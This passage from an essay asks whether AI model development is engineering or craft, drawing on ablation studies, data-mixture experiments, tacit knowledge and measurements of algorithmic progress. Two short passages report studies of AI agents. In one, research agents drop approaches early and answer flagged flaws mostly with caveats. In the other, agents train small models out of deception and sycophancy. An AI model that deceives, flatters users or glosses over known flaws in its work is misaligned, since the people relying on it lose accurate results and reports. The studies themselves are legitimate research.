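| 1 | 2.500 | 2.480 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.294 | 2.282 | 11.7 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 2.125 | 110 | 1.10 |

The new recipe does better in every comparison, but its advantage shrinks as compute increases and could disappear with another hundredfold increase. A team that had tested only the smallest model would have expected it to save about 18% of the compute on the full run, since 1/1.22 is about 0.82.

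Estimates of efficiency gains are also sensitive to small errors, because the loss curve is so flat. If the measured loss of 2.48 were off by 0.005 in either direction, the gain in the first row could be anything from 1.16 to 1.29. Luck becomes a bigger problem when a team tests many ideas. If it tried 100 useless changes, and each had a 5% chance of looking good by accident, it would expect to adopt about five. Retesting the apparent improvements on larger models should rule out most of the useless ones.

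The result also depends on whether builders compare designs by number of operations or by training time. Microsoft AI usually counts operations. It explains that programmers have often spent years making established designs run fast, so comparing training times can make a new idea look worse than it is. It uses training time for decisions about its existing machines.

MAI-Base-1 has experts in every second layer, while the more common design has them in every layer. Microsoft tested two versions of the common design against its own, one with a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing, and one without. The version with the shared expert had an efficiency gain of 1.03, slightly better than Microsoft's layout, and the version without it had a gain of 0.94. Measured by training time, though, they scored only 0.82 and 0.73, so Microsoft kept its own design.

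The shared expert helped the common layout but brought little or no benefit to Microsoft's. A team that tried it only in Microsoft's layout would have called it useless, and one that tried the common layout only without it would have called that layout inferior. A search that tests changes one at a time can therefore miss a combination that works well. Teams still search this way because they can't test every combination, and because changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which helped.

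The accepted changes added up over several generations of Microsoft's models. Relative to version 2 of the design, version 3 had an efficiency gain of 1.40 and version 4 a gain of 1.69. Version 5, which became MAI-Base-1, stayed at 1.69 because its main change was a larger model. These figures count operations, and part of the saving was lost in practice because the chips ran at 22% of their theoretical speed with version 2 but 20% with version 5. The gain in training time was therefore roughly 1.69 × 20/22, or about 1.5. Microsoft measured the gain on its own models, and it refers to loss rather than usefulness, but such a substantial improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that builders are just tinkering.

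### A ranking that reversed at large scale

Builders rely more heavily on small models when they search for a data mixture, because there are so many possible mixtures. Microsoft, for example, tested 61 mixtures of web text, code and other data. It trained a model on each mixture at three sizes, from 131 million to 3 billion parameters, for a total of 183 models. No mixture was best at everything. Among the best ones, a lower loss on code came with a higher loss on web text, so the team needed its weighted target to compare mixtures.

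Small models can show which data mixture is best for a large model only if the mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a 2026 survey, describes this assumption, called rank invariance, as the core assumption of RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures and uses the results to predict the best one. Builders need to predict only which mixture will perform best, not the large model's loss, so the assumption is less demanding than it may sound.

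There is some good evidence that small models can be used to rank data mixtures for larger ones. *Domain2Vec* (2025) combined two text collections in six different proportions and trained models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on them. On any given set of test texts, the ranking of the proportions was almost the same at both sizes. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) applies statistical methods first developed for blending ingredients. It fits simple formulas to the results of 512 mixtures, each tested on a tiny model, and uses them to rank mixtures for larger models. Even the simplest formula, which ignores interactions between the sources, recovered most of the ranking for models up to about a thousand times larger. The result is less certain at the largest size, where only 64 mixtures were available for comparison. The approach resembles Durand's propeller tests, but it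 varies proportions of text instead of blade width and pitch.

While working on an earlier generation of models, Microsoft found a case where the assumption failed. It had two promising data mixtures, one about half code and the other with much more STEM text (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). With 5 billion active parameters, the STEM-heavy mixture gave the lower loss on held-out STEM text, as the team had intended. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens and changing nothing else. The STEM-heavy model led on STEM text at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead.

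Microsoft AI suspects that two sources of good STEM material helped the smaller model a lot but were less useful at larger scale because they lacked variety. The sources contained many near-copies and covered a narrow range of content. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture (roughly 2.4 trillion tokens) and 0.3% of the other (roughly 60 billion).

The explanation is plausible and fits the timing of the crossing, since a model that trains for longer has more opportunity to exhaust a repetitive source. But the two mixtures also differed in other ways. A direct test would remove only those two sources from the STEM-heavy mixture and train the large model again, but Microsoft reports no such run. The compute required may be one reason. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the two large runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the later main run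 of MAI-Base-1.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) also argues that repetition is why the results of mixture experiments fail to carry over to larger scale. Microsoft's mathematical data shows how this can happen. The team had about 300 billion tokens of it, which made up 5.4% of the final mixture, and the main run went through each text more than five times on average. A 100-billion-token trial with that mixture would include only 5.4 billion tokens of mathematics, with almost no repeated text. It would therefore measure the benefit of fresh mathematical text but not the loss from repetition.

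Microsoft deals with this by shrinking the sources in its ladder tests, so that the small models repeat them about as often as the large one will. In the example, the trial would use only about 1 billion different tokens of mathematics and go through them five times. For MAI-Base-1, the team also let no dataset repeat more than eight times. It then trained a few of the best mixtures with 2.8 times the compute of the main mixture search, and the winner no longer changed with scale. This is reassuring, although the full run probably used far more compute than these tests.

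The favourable studies don't contradict Microsoft's result, because their largest models had only 1 billion and 1.6 billion parameters. Together, the results suggest that small models usually rank mixtures correctly for models that are moderately larger, and that builders can identify and design around the causes of some reversals. But Microsoft learned about this reversal by training the large models, and there may be other causes that nobody has found yet.

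### A bug that the experiments couldn't catch

Hugging Face's account of building SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model, includes many of the team's mistakes. The team's main rule, which it calls "derisking", is never to change anything without testing that the change helps. The team ran more than 100 ablations. A typical one trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs.

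These tests contradicted some sensible expectations. Another team had published evidence that code improves a model's general reasoning and had recommended that code make up 25% of the training text. When Hugging Face tried 25%, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly. With 10% code, those scores were no better than with none, but Hugging Face kept the 10% because it wanted the model to be able to program. In earlier projects, the company had tried two automatic methods for choosing a mixture, and neither beat careful manual testing.

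The team also changed its choice of optimiser when it moved to a larger model. On models with 1 billion parameters, two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than AdamW, a common version of Adam. At 3 billion parameters, training with the newer ones broke down more often, so the team went back to AdamW. A bug the team found later may have caused some of the breakdowns, so it isn't clear that they were due to the model's size.

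The team discovered that bug during the main run. After about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on benchmarks than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mixture. The loss was falling smoothly, with no sign of trouble. Because the team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, it suspected tensor parallelism, a technique that splits the weights of each layer between GPUs. SmolLM2 had been small enough to train without it.

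To check, the team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters twice, once with the splitting and once without. The split model was clearly worse. Training starts from random weights, and a number called a seed determines which ones. Each GPU should have had its own seed, but all of them used the same one, so the parts of a layer started out correlated instead of independent. The model could still learn, but less efficiently. The team found the fix, a few lines of code, within a day of noticing the poor scores, and then restarted the run from the beginning.

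Hugging Face had used the same splitting in its earlier tests with 3 billion parameters, and the results had looked reasonable. An ablation compares two models, so it can miss a fault that both have, and more ablations of the usual kind probably wouldn't have helped. Hugging Face found the fault only because it had saved versions of SmolLM2 to compare with.

This episode doesn't strongly support either side. Nobody foresaw that a carelessly set seed would waste a trillion tokens of training, but the team found the cause by elimination and confirmed it with a controlled experiment, as a good engineer in any field would. The cause was an ordinary software mistake, like the rounding bug in Rahimi's talk.

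Hugging Face also offers a rule for interpreting small tests. A builder can confidently reject a change that does harm at small scale, but a change that helps needs a longer trial before anyone relies on it. The second half is good advice, but Microsoft's mixtures are a counterexample to the first. Anyone using the small models' results to choose a mixture for STEM would have wrongly rejected the code-heavy one. The rule may work better for architecture than for data.

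### How much of the compute goes into experiments

Experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took 161,280 GPU-hours, 58% as many as the 276,480 used for the main pre-training run. The team needed that much extra compute even though the model was small and conventional in design and they already had a working recipe from SmolLM2.

Companies at the frontier seem to spend a much larger share on things other than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of models it released. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their spending before going public, with shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

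The OpenAI figure is a rough estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which still relied on projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. If research actually cost $1 billion, the share of the final runs rises from 9.6% to about 12%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption. Epoch also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it used the probable size of the cluster and the length of the run.

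The other 90% paid for ablations, but also for generating synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

The large budget for experiments shows that AI builders can't calculate the best recipe, since they would hardly spend billions to find out something they could work out on paper. But engineers in other fields also test things they can't calculate, as Durand did with propellers. We would expect a large budget whether AI development were a craft or an engineering discipline without much theory, so its size doesn't help us tell which it is.

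### Where the candidates come from

The ladder can only reject bad ideas, so builders need another source of good ones. Many come from other people's models. Hugging Face advises builders to start from a design that already works, because thousands of earlier experiments have exposed its faults. Moonshot AI did this when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft took the pattern of its attention layers from Google's Gemma 3.

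Other ideas come from working out why something goes wrong. At the start of training, the attention step in Microsoft's model mostly averaged the earlier tokens, which made different tokens look alike, so the router sent too many of them to the same few experts. The team reasoned that it could avoid this by starting the step's output at zero and letting training increase it gradually. When tested on the ladder, the change produced an efficiency gain, confirming the explanation.

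Some successful changes have much less reasoning behind them. Microsoft AI uses 15% dropout, which means randomly setting 15% of a layer's outputs to zero during training. As far as the team knows, such a high rate isn't standard practice. It suggests that dropout helps prevent overfitting, where a model learns its training text too specifically, but it kept dropout because it improved results on the ladder. The team also found that training on Wikipedia's raw markup worked better than training on cleaned-up text, although the markup is about three times as long. Its explanation after the fact is that cleaning sometimes loses tables and other details, but someone could just as easily have argued beforehand that clean text would work better.

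A program can propose candidate data mixtures by varying the proportions at random around a known mixture. People still define the categories and set the limits, but they don't need a hunch about each of the several thousand combinations. This method works only when the choices can be reduced to a list of numbers, and new architectures are much harder to generate this way.

Builders therefore decide what to keep by testing it, contrary to the popular picture of them guessing and hoping. Microsoft compares each candidate with a baseline under controlled conditions, measures the difference and adopts what passes, much as Vincenti describes engineers doing. Some candidates do start as guesses, but many are borrowed or follow from a diagnosis.

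The craft view is strongest on the step from small models to the large one. Engineers who test a scale model usually know something about the range in which its results hold. Microsoft and Hugging Face follow useful practices, such as testing at several sizes and matching the amount of repetition, but neither gives a general rule for how large a test must be before its result is safe to use. Each team has to decide that for itself, with a limited budget and its experience of small tests that misled it.

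## Intuition, research taste and know-how that is not written down

A team can publish the tests it ran more easily than the experience it uses to judge which tests to trust. If that experience matters a lot, outsiders with the same papers and chips should do worse than insiders. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar situation in physics.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

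*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced the spread of the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Journals had described the device, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. His interviewees also described two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

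Collins gives one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows that a wire connects the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and would then need a long wire to reach the electrode. The long wire would have too much inductance (opposition to a change in current), and the laser wouldn't work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

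The experts often didn't know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the laboratory receiving the advice found impossible. But two other teams built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

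Some of the difficulty was deliberate. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough to let anyone else do it.

Collins warned that his case was probably an unusually good illustration, because the field was new and experimental. The laboratories that arranged visits may also have been more determined than the others. Still, it is hard to explain why people who had "all the particulars" failed if the particulars were enough.

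A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), examines a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about 20 years, only a group in Moscow could get the very high values it reported. A team in Glasgow matched them in 1999, after a Russian physicist came to work in its laboratory. The Glasgow team said it had mainly learned patience from him. He would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he accepted a low reading. He also halved the time for pumping air out of the chamber before each attempt, so the team could make more attempts.

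Collins distinguishes five kinds of know-how that people can pass on through personal contact. The AI examples in the table don't come from his research.

| Kind | What it means | Possible example in AI | Can it be written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | A company's exact data mixture | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The holder doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | How often small test models repeated each text | Yes, once someone asks |
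| Ostensive | The holder can show it but not describe it | Which jumps in the loss are harmless | In part, by sharing many logs |
| Unrecognised | The holder does it without knowing that it matters | A rounding setting that a team has always used | Only after someone finds out that it matters |
| Uncognizable | The holder can do it without knowing how | A sense that a result looks wrong | Perhaps never |

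If AI followed the pattern of the laser, a team with the published recipe, similar data and enough compute would keep failing to match a result until it hired someone who had worked on it. The original team wouldn't be able to say in advance what was missing. Something like this could happen with reinforcement learning, where small rounding differences between two programs can ruin a run. The training formula doesn't show how the programs round, just as the laser's circuit diagram doesn't show the length of the wire.

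But most of an AI recipe is software, which people can copy exactly. A team that publishes its program passes on its rounding settings even if it doesn't know they matter. Collins calls this kind of packaging "turnkey" and lists it as one way a difficult procedure becomes routine. AI companies could therefore probably pass on more of their know-how in writing than the laser builders could. They often choose not to, but in those cases the barrier is secrecy rather than tacit knowledge.

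A researcher who worked on Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for the training that follows pre-training, provides some evidence for this. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, he estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. More than 20 people are credited on Tülu 3, but he thinks two to four focused engineers could apply its approach. This is one insider's estimate, about a project that was meant to be copied.

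### What researchers might mean by taste

AI researchers often call the skill that outsiders lack "research taste", meaning the ability to choose which experiments to run and to interpret their results. The economist W. Brian Arthur calls something similar "deep craft". *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, quotes his description, which includes "Knowing what is likely to work and what not to work". The Interconnects essay describes managing "yolo runs" well, that is, training runs that go ahead on choices nobody has properly tested, as "a coveted skill". It also credits success to "good decision-making by tech leads and managers", combined with many small attempts. The Tülu 3 team made many such attempts, evaluating about 1,000 saved versions of its models.

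Such praise may be deserved, but it doesn't identify the skill. A researcher with a good record may make better guesses about which ideas will work. She may guess no better than others but read results more accurately, so she drops bad ideas sooner and rescues good ones that failed for a trivial reason. Or she may have heard about failures that nobody published.

We could measure how well researchers guess by asking them to rank proposed experiments before anyone runs them. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work. Someone who picks at random needs 10 tests per success on average. A researcher whose top 20 choices include six that work needs only about 3.3. Her taste saves two-thirds of the compute per success, which would be worth a great deal to a company that spends most of its research budget on experiments.

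Skill at reading results needs a different test. Researchers could look at the first part of the logs from finished runs and judge whether to continue and what had gone wrong. Microsoft's team made such a call when it let its main run continue through the jumps in loss. A few hundred calls on runs with known outcomes would be much better evidence about skill than one correct call.

Knowledge of unpublished failures looks like intuition to outsiders. A researcher at a large company may dismiss an idea in seconds because a colleague tried it last year. But this is information that the company could write down in a list. If outsiders caught up with insiders after reading the list, we would know that the insiders' advantage was mostly information. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest a similar test for machines, comparing a model trained only on what worked in a field with one trained on the failures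 too. They want scientists to document failures routinely, but note that companies and academic groups have little incentive to give away a competitive advantage.

### How much of the difference between models is "secret sauce"

Another approach is to look at the finished models. If a company has valuable know-how that others lack, its models should do better than other companies' models trained with the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated its training compute as six operations per parameter per token. They then fitted this equation:

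ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + residual

Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the usual S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period term captures progress that developers share over time, the developer term captures whatever one company's models have in common, and the residual captures everything else. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%.

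A model's developer accounted for 14 to 18% of the differences in performance. In some subsets, such as only the small or only the large models of major developers, the share was as high as 34%. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the differences, and 47% was unexplained.

We can convert any of these effects into an equivalent multiple of compute by dividing the effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result. The period term rose by 0.69 between the earliest and latest models, so shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10 to the power of 0.69/0.79). By the same conversion, DeepSeek used its compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times.

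These advantages mattered less for the best models. The top model in the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. In the latest period it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% with roughly 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues split the gain in log-odds as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
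| Developer | +0.3 |
| The particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Know-how mattered more for making small models good. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, with company-specific methods and shared progress contributing about equally.

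The frontier result relies on outside estimates of how much compute companies such as OpenAI used. When Mertens and colleagues left out the models with such estimates, compute was still the largest factor. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the study provides little evidence about know-how in large-scale reinforcement learning.

I think a bigger problem is that a comparison between developers can't detect a skill they all have. If every leading company knows how to keep a huge run stable, this know-how doesn't affect their relative scores, but a newcomer without it might waste the entire budget. The study treats each model's compute as given, although using 5,000 times more of it successfully takes skill. The 80 to 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that anyone with enough chips could have built GPT-4.5.

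The study also found large differences within companies. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as well as one at the 10th. At equal compute, this is roughly the difference between scoring 30% and 60%. It's tempting to conclude that success depends on which team happened to build the model, or on luck, but the residual contains much besides skill and luck:

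- **Specialisation.** A company may build one model for general questions and another for programming, and the second can do badly on MMLU-Pro while being excellent at its job. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap within companies was 186-fold, which suggests that some models were aimed at mathematics and others weren't.
- **Distillation.** A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. The calculation counts only the small model's own training, so some of the compute behind its abilities is missing and it looks unusually efficient.
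- **Shared base models.** The data contains many variants of the same models. On the main leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used, 770 entries came from only 211 base models. Such variants usually get the same compute figure, so any difference between their scores goes into the residual.
- **The benchmark.** The main result depends on one exam. A team that trained its model on similar questions would look more efficient without having built a generally better model.

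The developer term has similar problems, since it includes good data and access to a strong teacher model as well as skill. Companies seem to have lasting advantages, but the study can't show how much of that comes from tacit knowledge.

### Whether machines can acquire taste

AI agents, models that use a computer and carry out long tasks by themselves, offer a more direct test. They start with much of what researchers have written down but no laboratory experience. Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect this to hold them back, because papers leave out the failures and much of the reasoning. They treat mathematics as an apparent exception, since mathematicians write down more of what they know. If agents nevertheless do good research, either the written record contains more than it seems to or agents can quickly learn the rest through practice.

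In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

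The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas were fairly good, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse once results came in. The agent working on tables tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dropped them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

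The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. However, the AI reviewers listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents rarely considered starting again, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000. Their main weakness was therefore in reading results and acting on them, which is more specific than a lack of creativity.

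Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same failures.

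Agents did much better in an experiment from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Opus 4.8 agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and received a score:

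share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise a combined score over three to five benchmarks, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

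This result isn't strong evidence that human taste adds nothing, because the comparison favoured the agents. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues point out that some of its lead was probably luck in the scoring, and for these reasons they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The figures also come from researchers at the company whose model they were testing, although they published their code and benchmarks.

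The agents seem to have succeeded by testing many ideas. They mostly used well-known approaches, and 98% of their methods for the problem of flattering users were of the same general type. An agent that can run an experiment in half an hour and get an automatic score doesn't need to know beforehand which idea will work, just as Paul Ehrlich's chemists didn't need to know which arsenic compound would.

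Chen and colleagues also found a hint that writing down failures is useful. The agents posted every result, including the bad ones, to a shared forum. In one run without the forum, they closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%. A single run isn't much evidence, but the drop is what we would expect if part of taste is just knowing what others have tried.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. This claim is also self-reported, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical documentation, doesn't mention the contribution. Even if the claim is accurate, the researchers may still have made all the decisions that call for taste.

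The results of the two experiments are compatible. Agents did well when someone else had chosen the goal and a quick test showed whether they were getting closer. They did badly when they had to decide for themselves whether a result was good enough or an approach was worth keeping. Much of the work of improving a model, such as testing changes on Microsoft's ladder, is closer to the first situation. But people chose what the ladder measures, and they have to decide when to trust a small test.

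Agents will also find it harder to replace taste with testing when experiments take weeks, because they could try only a few ideas and each bad choice would waste weeks. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest training a model to predict whether an idea will work before anyone tests it. If such a model could beat experienced researchers at predicting the results of new experiments, it would show that a machine can learn the guessing part of taste from examples, even if nobody, including the researchers who have it, could write it down.

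## Few large discoveries or many small ones

Picking good ideas matters most when a few of them are worth far more than the rest. If thousands of small improvements drive AI progress, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over a few years. But if progress depends on one or two discoveries a decade, luck matters a great deal, however skilled the researchers are. Some evidence supports each view, and which one is right depends partly on how researchers measure an improvement.

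### How Google researchers found the Transformer

Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary of it. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep in the summary and what to drop. Recurrent networks have two obvious drawbacks. They can't process the 1,000th token until they have processed the 999 before it, so they make poor use of GPUs, which are fast because they do many calculations at once. They can also lose information from the first token over the 999 updates that follow.

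According to NVIDIA, which hosted seven of the Transformer's eight inventors on a panel in 2024, the team set out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed relying on attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens directly. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and the new idea was to use it without the recurrent part. Other groups were also trying to do without recurrence, mostly by using convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens.

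The Transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), came from diagnosing a known weakness and then doing a lot of trial and error. The paper's note on who did what credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants" and two others with rewriting the team's software, "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research".

The team tested the Transformer mainly on translation, where it beat the best earlier systems and took less compute to train. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) also thought it "particularly well suited for language understanding", and the team planned in the paper to extend it to images, audio and video. But they didn't forecast general-purpose assistants in either text, or that the Transformer's lead over recurrent networks would keep growing as companies used more compute. That growing lead turned out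 to be important for measuring progress.

### Looking for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly methods had improved overall. They fitted a scaling law to 231 models, allowing each parameter and each token of training data to count for more over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and said they hadn't directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

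Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the methods responsible for that progress. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. It needed 87% more when a rescaling step (a relative of batch normalisation) came after each layer's main calculation instead of before it. It needed 44% more with an older way of encoding each token's position in the text, and 17% more with an older formula inside the feed-forward step. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5% in the compute needed.

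Combining these changes produced less than the product of their separate gains. Four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55 produced a gain of only 1.33 together. Multiplying all the separate estimates from the LSTM to the modern Transformer predicted a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Replacing one part of a modern design with an old one exaggerates how much that part has improved. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

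Adding outside estimates for experts, data and tokenizers raised the total at this small scale to about 76, still a tiny fraction of 22,000.

### Why the Transformer's lead grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted scaling laws. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to 1/*C*⁰·⁰⁹³ for the Transformer and 1/*C*⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM, where *C* is compute. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the Transformer's reducible loss by about 19%. The LSTM needs about 24 times more compute (10 to the power of 0.093/0.067) for the same reduction. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5.

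This suggests why the small experiments accounted for so little. The total gain is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach's figure for typical notable models in 2023. Because gains multiply, they are easier to compare as doublings of efficiency.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
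| Chinchilla's correction of the split between model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else included, mainly experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total, after rounding | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The Chinchilla correction also matters more at larger scale, because the old advice gets further from the best split as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the correction's gain as 3.7 using the constants from Hoffmann's faulty fit. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants give about 2.4. This doesn't affect the 88%, because Gundlach's team measured a Transformer with a good split and used the calculation only to divide the credit between the two changes.

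The two changes also came about differently. Hoffmann and colleagues found the better split through systematic training runs, so a large advance doesn't have to start from a lucky hunch.

Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a gain of only 7.2, or about 20% of all progress in methods. Their formula probably explains much of the difference. They assumed that a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, which makes its efficiency gain almost constant. If the true gain grew with model size, they would have attributed that growth to the passing of time, because compute also rose from year to year. The same mistake could explain why they saw no clear slowdown after the Transformer appeared. Progress may have continued because researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate, or because the Transformer gave larger gains as models grew.

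The choice of baseline can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. If a company trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increased the compute, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, although the company had invented nothing. Its efficiency would remain twice that of a Transformer without experts every year. Much of the measured progress is also absent in small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

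### How far to trust the reconstruction

Gundlach's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number that MAI-Base-1 uses for each token. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. To reach 2023 compute budgets, the team extrapolated the LSTM's curve by roughly five orders of magnitude. As with other scaling laws, a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the estimate the further the curve is extended. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

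The two large changes accounted for most of the progress in all of these cases, so that conclusion is more secure than the figure of 3,360. But it still depends on the comparison with the LSTM being fair. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute, which would shrink the Transformer's share of the progress. However, a separate study of speech models also found that Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did.

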